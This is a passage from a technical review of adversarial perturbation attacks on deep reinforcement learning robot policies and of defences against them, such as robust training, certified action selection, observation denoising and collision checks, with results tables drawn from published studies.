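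Without access to the weights, Pan and colleagues had to estimate each gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the output changed. This takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for an 84 by 84 image. They cut the number to about 6,000 by concentrating on the neighbours of pixels already found to be influential. A fixed pattern made this way from the same 12 critical frames left the car with 29 points, compared with 30 for the full set of queries.

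### Adversaries that learn

Gradient methods search for the perturbation that changes the current action most, but the Walker2d tests showed that perturbations chosen for their effect on future return can do far more damage. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can find such perturbations.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called STAR. Gradients determine the direction of each change, and a network trained by reinforcement learning determines how much of the perturbation budget each input gets. In an illustration with a four-wheeled robot, spreading a perturbation evenly over all the inputs caused only a slight detour. Concentrating the same budget on readings from in front of the robot made it run into hazards and miss its goal.

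The main tests used simulated four-legged robots. The table gives the results for one of them, Aliengo, whose policy was trained with PPO and receives joint angles, speeds and other body measurements. Each result is an average over 20 episodes with ε at 0.025.

| Perturbation | Reward lost | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| One gradient step | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Best method with repeated gradient steps | 28.4% | 9.9% |
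| STAR | 33.9% | 13.5% |

The gap between STAR and the best gradient method is only about twice its standard error, so it is less certain than the gap between either method and a single gradient step. On a second robot, ANYmal, STAR removed 45.4 per cent of the reward and the best gradient method removed 38.2 per cent. The Aliengo policy was not very steady even without perturbation, and a steadier policy might lose less reward. By the published definition of a fall, the Aliengo policy fell about once every two seconds of walking when unperturbed and about once every 0.7 seconds with STAR.

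### Forcing a chosen behaviour

Lin and colleagues made an early attempt to lead an agent to a chosen state. They trained a separate network to predict future video frames, used it to plan actions leading to that state, and perturbed each frame so that the agent took the next planned action. When the target was less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in three of five games. It worked less well in the other two, where enemies appeared at random and the predictions were less accurate.

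Yamabe and colleagues (ICLR 2026) wanted to control a policy's behaviour from start to finish. They trained a simulated robot arm to do one task, such as opening a window, then tried to make it do the opposite by changing only its observations. Their adversary learns from a few demonstrations of the target behaviour. A second network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the disturbed arm's behaviour, and the adversary earns a reward when this network mistakes the arm's behaviour for a demonstration. In the most restricted version, the adversary has no access to the policy's weights or chosen actions.

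The table shows the disturbed arm's average score on the adversary's task over 50 episodes. The second column gives the score of a policy trained for that task.

| Adversary's task | Policy trained for it | Random noise | White-box gradients at each step | Learned, without weights or actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,036 |
| Close a drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,626 |
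| Unlock a door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,123 |
| Open a window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 557 |

Although the gradient method used the policy's weights and a second policy that performed the desired task, it did much worse than the learned adversary on the first three tasks because it treated each step separately. Neither method could make the arm open a window. Yamabe and colleagues explain that some pairs of tasks involve such different movements that no small change to the observations will make a policy trained for one perform the other.

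The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 after every input had been rescaled to a standard spread. The paper reports that learned adversaries are less effective against policies with image inputs, so the results apply more to an arm that receives joint positions than to a robot that steers by camera. The paper also proposes a defence, which makes the policy less sensitive early in an episode.

### Why weak tests overstate robustness

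If one method of perturbation lowers the policy's return by 3 per cent, the worst-case loss is at least 3 per cent and could be far higher, because a test reveals only the damage caused by the perturbations tried.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, showed this with simulated cars that navigate by laser scanner and motion sensors. The policies, trained with TRPO, output a bell curve over speeds and steering angles. The usual gradient test draws one action from the curve and pushes the output away from it, but a nearby speed may do just as well. Their method, DAPGD, pushes the whole curve away from its original position, using the Bhattacharyya distance between the original curve p and the disturbed curve q:

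distance = −ln ∫ √(p(a) q(a)) da

If the two curves have the same spread σ and their means differ by Δ, the distance between them is Δ²/(8σ²). With a spread of 0.1, moving the mean speed from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a distance of 0.5, and moving it from 0.4 to 0.8 gives a distance of 2.

| Perturbation (ε = 0.1) | Reach a goal | Drive in a circle | Press buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 42.1 | 9.1 |
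| One gradient step | 23.1 | 40.9 | 7.5 |
| 50 steps against one sampled action | 24.6 | 41.4 | 8.4 |
| 50 steps, TPGD | 20.3 | 33.9 | 6.5 |
| 50 steps, DAPGD | 20.1 | 33.4 | 5.9 |

In the circle task, a tester using a single gradient step would report a loss of 3 per cent, while one using DAPGD would report 21 per cent. More computation didn't guarantee a stronger test, since 50 steps against a sampled action did less damage than one ordinary step in all three tasks. TPGD, an older method that also compares whole distributions, came close to DAPGD in the first two tasks, so most of the improvement seems to come from attacking the whole distribution rather than from the particular distance Duan and colleagues chose.

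Weak tests are most misleading when used to evaluate a defence designed against them. Duan and colleagues trained their policies further against the 50-step perturbations aimed at a sampled action. In the button task, the retrained policy scored 9.3 under those perturbations, slightly above the original policy's undisturbed score, but only 7.5 under DAPGD.

Tekgul and Marchal found a more extreme case with DQN agents playing Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. One defence predicts each new frame from earlier ones and uses the prediction if the real frame seems altered. The other trains the policy to resist small perturbations.

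| Perturbation | No defence, ε = 0.01 | Frame prediction, ε = 0.01 | Robust training, ε = 0.01 | Robust training, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| New gradient for each input | −21 | 21 | 21 | −14.6 |
| Fixed pattern, different for each stacked frame | −21 | 0.7 | 21 | −20.6 |
| Fixed pattern, same for every frame | −19.8 | 0.4 | 21 | −20.6 |
| Fixed pattern from averaged gradients | −21 | −21 | 21 | −21 |

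Frame prediction looks like a perfect defence against perturbations computed from a new gradient for each input, but it is useless against a pattern based on averaged gradients. The agent with robust training won every point in all the tests with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and lost nearly every point at 0.02. A builder should therefore try several kinds of perturbation and raise the budget until the policy fails. At least one test should take the defence into account, because a real adversary would.

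Tekgul and Marchal's tests on simulated walking robots show that a test can easily be too weak. They chose perturbations that lowered the critic's value estimate and needed an ε of about 0.2 to mislead the policy effectively. They note that a lower value estimate doesn't necessarily make the actor choose a worse action, and suggest attacking the actor's action probabilities directly.

### Opponents that win by how they move

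A person in the corridor can walk in front of the robot but can't edit its camera images. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied whether an opponent could exploit a policy by movement alone, using simulated contests between two humanoid robots, each observing its own joints and the position of its opponent's. The victim policies had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues then trained new opponents with PPO for 20 million steps, without access to the victims' weights.

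In one contest, a runner must get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The usual blocker won 47 per cent of the games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether the runner's observations were responsible, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position, leaving both policies unchanged.

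| Runner's input | Loses to usual blocker | Loses to adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker's true position | 47% | 86% |
| Fixed position | 78% | 1% |

Hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner worse against a normal opponent, as expected, but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversary must therefore have won by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it.

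The adversary's strange posture alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so some of the adversary's success there could have come simply from being unfamiliar.

The method worked less well in sumo wrestling, where the adversary loses if it falls. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games, but against the other two victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It did worse still when both wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having only 15 joint positions with which to influence the victim, instead of 24. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer joint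 positions.

### A printed patch in front of a real robot

After testing their perturbations in simulation, Pan and colleagues tried them on a physical robot, which they believe no one had done before. They trained a DQN to drive a small Anki Vector toy robot around a walled playground. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 3 points for each forward move and lost 10 for each collision.

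The attack used a visible patch because an invisible change to the camera image would not survive printing. The patch was designed to make the robot choose the action it would normally rate worst. It was optimised over many random crops, rotations and changes in brightness and contrast so that it would still work when the printer or the viewing angle distorted it. Each position of the patch was tested from 50 viewing angles.

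| Position of the patch | Made with the weights | Made from queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 55% | 50% |
| Below | 48% | 38% |
| Above | 42% | 33% |
| Right | 37% | 31% |
| Left | 33% | 29% |

With 50 views, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, so the difference between the two methods at the front position could be due to chance, though the version made with the weights did better in all five positions. The main results also don't include an ordinary printed picture of the same size for comparison, so some of these successes may have come from putting any unfamiliar object in front of a robot that had trained in a bare playground. Still, the test shows that an adversary can change the robot's behavior without getting into its software.

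Pan and colleagues consider changes to the physical environment a more realistic risk than edited observations. In simulation, they trained an adversary to alter a one-legged robot's mass and inertia by up to 10 per cent to bring it to a chosen state, such as toppled over. The robot ended up almost exactly in that state, whereas random changes of the same size left it much further away.

### Whether the worst case matters

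A good objection to treating the Atari results as a forecast of real attacks is that somebody who can alter every pixel between the camera and the policy could probably send commands to the motors instead. Gleave and colleagues similarly note that pedestrians and other drivers can affect a self-driving car's camera image, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The objection applies much less to a printed patch or a hostile opponent, since neither requires access to the robot's software.

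Worst-case tests are also useful for a robot that nobody wants to attack. If no perturbation within ε can make the robot crash, no sensor error within ε can either, however rare. Gleave and colleagues similarly recommend using adversarial opponents to find unexpected failures in settings with no attacker.

This argument has two weaknesses. Failing to cause a crash in a test doesn't prove that no crash is possible, as the Pong results show, so only a mathematical proof can give the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only errors within the budget, and a knocked camera or a dirty lens changes many pixels by far more than 0.01.

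The number of inputs also affects how likely ordinary noise is to cause the failures found in a worst-case test. Suppose random noise independently moves each of ten laser distances up or down by ε. All ten will move in the most harmful direction once in 1,024 scans on average, or about every 100 seconds at ten scans per second. A robot that drives all day will encounter its worst case hundreds of times. With 28,224 pixel values, this will almost certainly never happen, and even a tenth of the worst-case shift in the network's output is about 17 times the typical shift from random noise. Real sensor errors are not independent, since a change in lighting affects the whole image at once, but they are unlikely to match a pattern calculated from the network's gradients.

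A worst-case test is therefore a practical check on rare failures when a robot steers by a few distance readings and the perturbations are limited to the sensor's measured error. If the robot steers by camera, testing with invisible pixel changes shows how fragile the network is but gives a poor estimate of how often it will fail. Printed patches, moving people and the ordinary faults described in the previous section are closer to what such a robot will encounter.

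## Making the policy less sensitive

A builder can reduce the effect of a perturbation by training the policy differently, by changing how it picks an action, or by repairing the observation before the policy uses it. The last two don't change the policy's weights, so they can protect a policy that already works.

### Penalising changes in the output

Training on perturbed observations works poorly as a remedy. Zhang and colleagues perturbed half the frames while a DQN agent learned Pong. The agent still lost every point when its observations were perturbed, and without perturbations it scored 10.1, compared with 21 after ordinary training. A PPO policy trained in a similar way for a one-legged robot, Hopper, scored 174 even without perturbations, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO.

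Their own method for DQN, SA-DQN (for "state-adversarial"), adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = DQN loss + κ × sum of max(m(o), −c) over the minibatch

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value for the true observation o. The margin m(o) is the largest value of Q(ô, a) − Q(ô, a\*) over all other actions a and all observations ô within the perturbation budget around o. The constant c is a small safety margin, and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

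Three steps from the dock, the corridor robot's forward move leads by 0.21. If the worst perturbation shifts this gap by 0.28, turning left leads by 0.07, so m(o) is 0.07 and training pushes it down. With c at 0.1, the penalty stops applying once going forward leads by 0.1 under every allowed perturbation. With c at 0.3, the network could satisfy the penalty only by overestimating the true gap, so robustness would conflict with accurate values.

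The program can search for the worst perturbation with repeated gradient steps, or calculate an upper bound on m(o). If the bound is below zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the action, so the action is certified. The table shows scores with no perturbation and with perturbations of one brightness level (ε = 1/255).

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, guaranteed limit | Actions certified |
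|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |

The guaranteed version lost about 12 per cent of its clean score in Freeway and 6 per cent in Bank Heist. In Road Runner, it certified only 47.5 per cent of actions, yet an attack using 50 gradient steps per frame did not lower its score. An uncertified action may therefore still be safe. The protection does not extend beyond the perturbation budget, ε, as Tekgul and Marchal found when they doubled it for their robustly trained Pong agent.

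For a policy that outputs a bell curve, SA-PPO penalises how far a perturbation can move the mean μ relative to the spread σ. For one motor, the penalty is

½ × largest (μ(ô) − μ(o))² / σ²

If σ is 0.1 and a perturbation can raise the mean speed from 0.4 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.5. If it can raise the speed to 0.6, the penalty is 2. The next table shows scores on simulated robots. The "perturbed" columns give the scores under the strongest of five kinds of perturbation.

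| Robot | PPO, clean | PPO, perturbed | SA-PPO, clean | SA-PPO, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot, and most SA-PPO policies were more robust to perturbation than ordinary ones. But the policy for Walker2d still lost half its score. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports that an adversary trained by reinforcement learning lowered SA-PPO's scores further than the earlier perturbations had.

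Yamabe and colleagues, whose adversary made a robot arm do the opposite of its task, designed a defence that also penalises sensitivity. An early change of action alters everything the robot observes afterwards, so their penalty is heaviest at the start of an episode and shrinks with time. If it shrank by 1 per cent per step, a change at step 100 would be penalised 37 per cent as heavily as one at the start. This leaves the policy freer to react later, but gives less protection to a robot whose most dangerous turn comes at the end of its route.

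### Training for the worst case

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, a method for DQN, A3C and PPO that accounts for some mistakes mattering more than others. For DQN, it calculates the range of values each action could receive within the perturbation budget and penalises overlap between the ranges. The penalty is larger when the actions differ more in value, so training concentrates on the harmful mistakes.

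The consequences of a mistake may also appear only later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, present WocaR, which learns a second action value, W, that assumes the worst allowed perturbation at every later step:

W(o, a) = r + γ min W(o′, a′), with the minimum over all actions a′ that a perturbation could cause

Suppose the corridor robot is one step from the end of the north corridor, where a left turn is worth 9.67 and a right turn through the fire door is worth −1. The ordinary value of driving up to the wall is 9.56. If an allowed perturbation could cause either turn, the worst-case value is −1.00. Training can raise the worst-case value by making the policy less sensitive at that wall or by teaching the robot a route that avoids the fire door. WocaR doesn't need to train an adversary, which saves simulation time. But if its estimate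 of which actions a perturbation could cause is too broad, the robot may avoid safe places.

Making the network less sensitive doesn't always help. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes an agent that used a table instead of a network to cross a grid with traps. An adversary that could shift the agent's reported position by only one square made the agent hit a trap repeatedly. The agent's values were exact, but its route was safe only if the reported position was correct.

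To deal with such weaknesses, the paper proposes alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). ATLA trains an adversary to minimise the return of a fixed policy, then trains the policy against that fixed adversary, and repeats. Memory helps because the policy no longer receives its true state, and policies with an LSTM were more robust than those without one.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that such alternating methods take twice as many training steps and have been limited to on-policy algorithms, which already need a lot of fresh data. It proposes an off-policy version. Even after alternating training, a different adversary may still find a new weakness.

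### Training against natural noise

Natural noise can change with the weather, although it isn't targeted at a policy's weak points. Domain randomisation improves the average result over many conditions, so a policy can still do badly in the hardest one. Distributionally robust training is instead meant to improve the result in the worst condition.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a simulated boat that steers around reefs and whirlpools with a laser scanner. They started from an implicit quantile network, a relative of DQN that predicts the spread of possible returns instead of only the average. The replay memory groups transitions by kind of noise, and training minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest:

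minimise over θ: the largest average loss of any noise group

The program solves this with a weighted mix of the groups' gradients, so it still learns from the easier groups. It uses the mix only in the network's last layer. Using it in every layer cut the success rate from 42 to 22 per cent.

In the heaviest noise, robust training raised the success rate from 37 to 42 per cent and lowered the collision rate from 57 to 55 per cent. The paper's headline figures are a 13.5 per cent gain in success, which is the same increase in relative terms, and a 12.3 per cent cut in collisions, which comes from a more cautious way of picking actions. Picking actions that way, the boat reached its goal only 30 per cent of the time. Ordinary DQN succeeded in 4 per cent of runs, so predicting the spread of returns probably helped far more than robust training did.

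RobustVLA, a fine-tuning method for vision-language-action models by Zhang and colleagues, adds two penalties to PPO's objective. The first is the squared gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to the observation, capped at a limit. The second is the squared distance between the policy's mean actions before and after an update, which keeps its behaviour from changing abruptly. One version also increases the noise added during training as the success rate rises and reduces it as the rate falls.

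On simulated arm tasks, RobustVLA averaged 82.5 per cent success when the camera images were shifted, rotated, recoloured or partly hidden. RIPT-VLA, which uses reinforcement learning without these penalties, averaged 80.8 per cent. Shifted images caused the most failures, and RobustVLA did only slightly better on them, with 42.1 per cent success against 39.5 for RIPT-VLA. The first penalty limits how much the policy responds to tiny changes, whereas shifting an image changes many pixels by a large amount.

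With both rotated images and noisy movements, RIPT-VLA succeeded in 78.2 per cent of episodes, RobustVLA with fixed noise in 78.7 per cent, and RobustVLA with adjustable noise in 82.1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the noise schedule rather than the penalties.

### Choosing the safest action

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) left a trained DQN unchanged and replaced the rule that picks its actions. Their method, CARRL, considers every possible true observation within a maximum error ε of the sensor reading and picks the action with the highest guaranteed minimum value across them.

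Suppose a robot can pass in front of a person, with a Q-value of 10, or wait, with a Q-value of 9. If the person is slightly closer than the sensor indicates, passing might be worth as little as 4, while waiting is worth at least 8 wherever the person is within the sensor's margin of error. DQN passes because passing has the higher Q-value, but CARRL waits because waiting has the higher worst-case value.

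Finding the exact minimum takes too long, so the program calculates a lower limit by passing ranges through the network. The difficulty comes from units that turn negative inputs into zero. If such a unit's input z lies between 1 and 3, so does its output. If z could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the program encloses the output between two lines, 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). At z = −1 the lower line gives −0.75, although the unit never outputs less than zero. These errors push the lower limit further below the exact minimum, and they grow as the range widens.

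Once every unit has such limits, the lower limit on Q is a weighted sum of the inputs. Its minimum within the budget is its value at the sensor reading minus

ε₁|w₁| + ε₂|w₂| + … + εₙ|wₙ|

where wᵢ is the weight on input i. Each input has its own budget, so a robot that knows its goal exactly can set that error to zero.

The calculation also gives a certificate, an upper limit on the value the robot can lose by not knowing the true observation. It is the highest value any action could have minus the guaranteed minimum value of the chosen action. If passing could be worth at most 11, the robot loses no more than 11 − 8 = 3 points by waiting. The certificate assumes that the network's values are correct and that the sensor error stays within ε. If the network wrongly gives a high value to driving into a glass door, the certificate won't reveal the mistake.

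Everett and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated vehicle that moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of direction. The vehicle had to reach a goal while avoiding another agent, such as a pedestrian, that moved straight ahead without giving way. Noise or an adversary altered only the other agent's measured position. Collisions fell as the assumed error ε rose, and the average reward recovered much of its loss, up to an ε of about 0.1 metres.

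When the budget rose above about 0.2 metres, the reward fell sharply. At 2 metres, the vehicle ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. The limits on Q had become very loose, and the detours took the vehicle to places where its network had little training. Loose limits made little difference at small budgets. Below 0.1 metres, a slower calculation with tighter limits chose the same action more than 99 per cent of the time. CARRL took 1.85 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.30 for ordinary DQN.

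Gaussian noise has no maximum, so Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95 per cent of errors in a single reading. With ten independent laser distances, all ten errors fall within that range only 63 per cent of the time. The same rule works for actor-critic policies with a small set of actions, using the scores from which the action probabilities are computed, but Everett and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work.

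### Cleaning the observation

A separate network can try to undo a perturbation before the policy receives it. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, used two recurrent networks for this:

1. The detector learns to compress and reconstruct sequences of normal observations. If any value in the reconstruction differs from the input by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
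2. The denoiser learns to recover true observations from perturbed ones. It replaces the observation only after an alarm.

The denoiser trains on perturbed copies of recorded observations, so the robot never has to move while under attack. This matters on hardware, where ATLA's training could cause many falls.

The next table compares the two defences on PPO policies. The "worst" columns give the lowest average score under four kinds of perturbation, two of which the denoiser had not trained on.

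| Robot | No defence, worst | ATLA, clean | ATLA, worst | Detect and denoise, clean | Detect and denoise, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 217 | 3,220 | 1,761 | 3,201 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d | −38 | 3,819 | 1,430 | 3,980 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 274 | 6,294 | 4,617 | 7,634 | 3,765 |
| Ant | −351 | 5,313 | 3,765 | 5,538 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 396 | 4,108 | 2,719 | 4,429 | 1,695 |

Detection and denoising kept at least 95 per cent of the original clean score on every robot, and its clean score was higher than ATLA's on four of the five. ATLA's worst score was higher on four of the five, by a particularly large margin on Ant. Xiong and colleagues also report strong results for defended TD3 policies, but TD3 is a different learning algorithm from the one used with ATLA, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the defence.

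The adversaries in this table did not know about the detector. When Xiong and colleagues designed perturbations to fool both the detector and the policy, the score fell by up to another 28 per cent, but in several cases it rose, once by 63 per cent. An adversary that knows about the defence could always reuse the old perturbation, so a higher score means the new search was weak, and the true worst-case score may be lower than these results suggest. Tekgul and Marchal's frame-prediction defence also appeared perfect until they tried a different perturbation.

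#### Repairing degraded video

Cleaning may be more useful against ordinary faults, which don't adapt to the defence. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a front end called ACO-MoE. A shared network processes each image, and a router picks one of several smaller networks to repair it. In simulation, the chosen network corrects the colours and marks the robot and task objects, and the program replaces everything else with a plain background.

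They tested it on eight simulated tasks with images degraded by rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and compression, switching between types of degradation within an episode. The controller, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, averaged 769 on clean images and 562 on degraded ones. Repair raised the average on degraded images to 730, recovering 81 per cent of the lost score. The benefit varied widely between tasks. In a running task the score rose from 13 to 699, but in a finger-spinning task it rose only from 483 to 489, compared with 543 on clean images.

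Removing the training signal for the foreground cut the score by 27 to 84 per cent on seven of the eight tasks. The controller kept 70 to 97 per cent of its score without degradation when tested under six kinds of degradation absent from training.

For a real robot arm, Fang and colleagues trained a version that returns the whole repaired image. They then tested a vision-language-action model on putting a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. The model succeeded every time on clean images.

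| Condition | Successes without repair | Successes with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur added by software | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance. But Fang and colleagues chose blur and severe darkness because the other faults had little effect on the policy. Even at full strength, rain, snow, haze, noise and compression raised its error in predicting joint movements by at most 8 per cent. Fang and colleagues also trained the front end on demonstrations from the same setting, and they list natural motion blur and dirty lenses among the conditions still to test. Repairing both camera images took 1.3 milliseconds, about 1 per cent of the time the policy needed for one prediction.

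### Separate sensors and a collision check

A repair network can't recover an obstacle that the image doesn't show, but another sensor may still detect it. A clean depth camera protected Chattopadhyay and colleagues' agent from dirt on its colour camera in this way. Two sensors help less when they share a weakness. Glass can mislead a laser scanner and a depth camera at the same place, and darkness affects all of a robot's colour cameras. A policy with two sensors may still rely almost entirely on one, so the builder should block each in turn and measure the effect.

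A collision check adds protection that doesn't depend on the policy. A short program compares the planned movement with the distance to the nearest obstacle and stops the robot if there isn't enough room. The minimum distance is

d = v × delay + v² / (2b) + margin

where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second needs 17.5 centimetres plus the margin. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2.2 metres plus the margin.

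Pham and colleagues' navigation agents all benefited from a simple collision guard. Such a guard should have its own sensor, because if it shares the policy's camera, an altered image could make both fail. The guard can't correct a wrong turn into an empty corridor, and it may leave the robot stuck in a crowd. A drone can't simply stop in the air as a wheeled robot can on the ground, so its program needs a safe manoeuvre instead.

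### When one kind of robustness reduces another

Protection against small perturbations doesn't necessarily extend to natural changes. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested Atari policies under changes such as blur, rotation, and shifts in brightness and contrast. Policies with state-of-the-art adversarial training were less robust to these changes than ordinary ones.

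This is consistent with the SA-DQN results, because a guarantee for changes of one brightness level doesn't cover larger ones, and making a room slightly darker can change every pixel by 20 levels. Korkmaz's result is strong evidence against using adversarial scores as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence about robots. It comes from particular training methods on video games, and a robot with joint sensors or a laser scanner faces different natural changes.

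Training on natural faults can backfire too, as it did for Xu and colleagues' policy without memory. After any robust training, the builder should repeat the clean and ordinary-fault tests, including faults the training didn't cover.

### Choosing a defence

A robot that can hurt someone or damage itself should have a separate collision check whichever policy it uses, because the check takes little computation and also catches mistakes unrelated to perturbations. The other choices depend on which test the policy failed.

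If blur, dirt or darkness causes the failures, a second sensor is the most direct remedy. If there is no room for one, an image-repair network is a good option because the builder can train it on recorded images and leave a working policy unchanged. If the camera has moved or the robot starts in unfamiliar positions, the policy itself needs more varied training, because repairing the image won't make up for situations its training didn't cover.

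CARRL suits a robot with a few well-understood distance readings and a short list of actions. The builder can set ε from the sensor's measured error, then lower it if the robot takes long detours or runs out of time. For a robot with continuous motor commands and a fast simulator, SA-PPO is a sensible first step because it adds only a penalty to ordinary training. ATLA with memory is worth the extra training if a learned adversary can still make the robot fall.

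Methods that assume a small change to each input do not protect against a printed patch, which changes a few pixels completely. The builder has to put patches in front of the camera and test whether the second sensor and the collision check prevent an accident.

Combined defences also need testing as one system. For instance, if a denoiser runs before CARRL, ε has to cover the denoiser's errors as well as the sensor's, or the certificate no longer holds.
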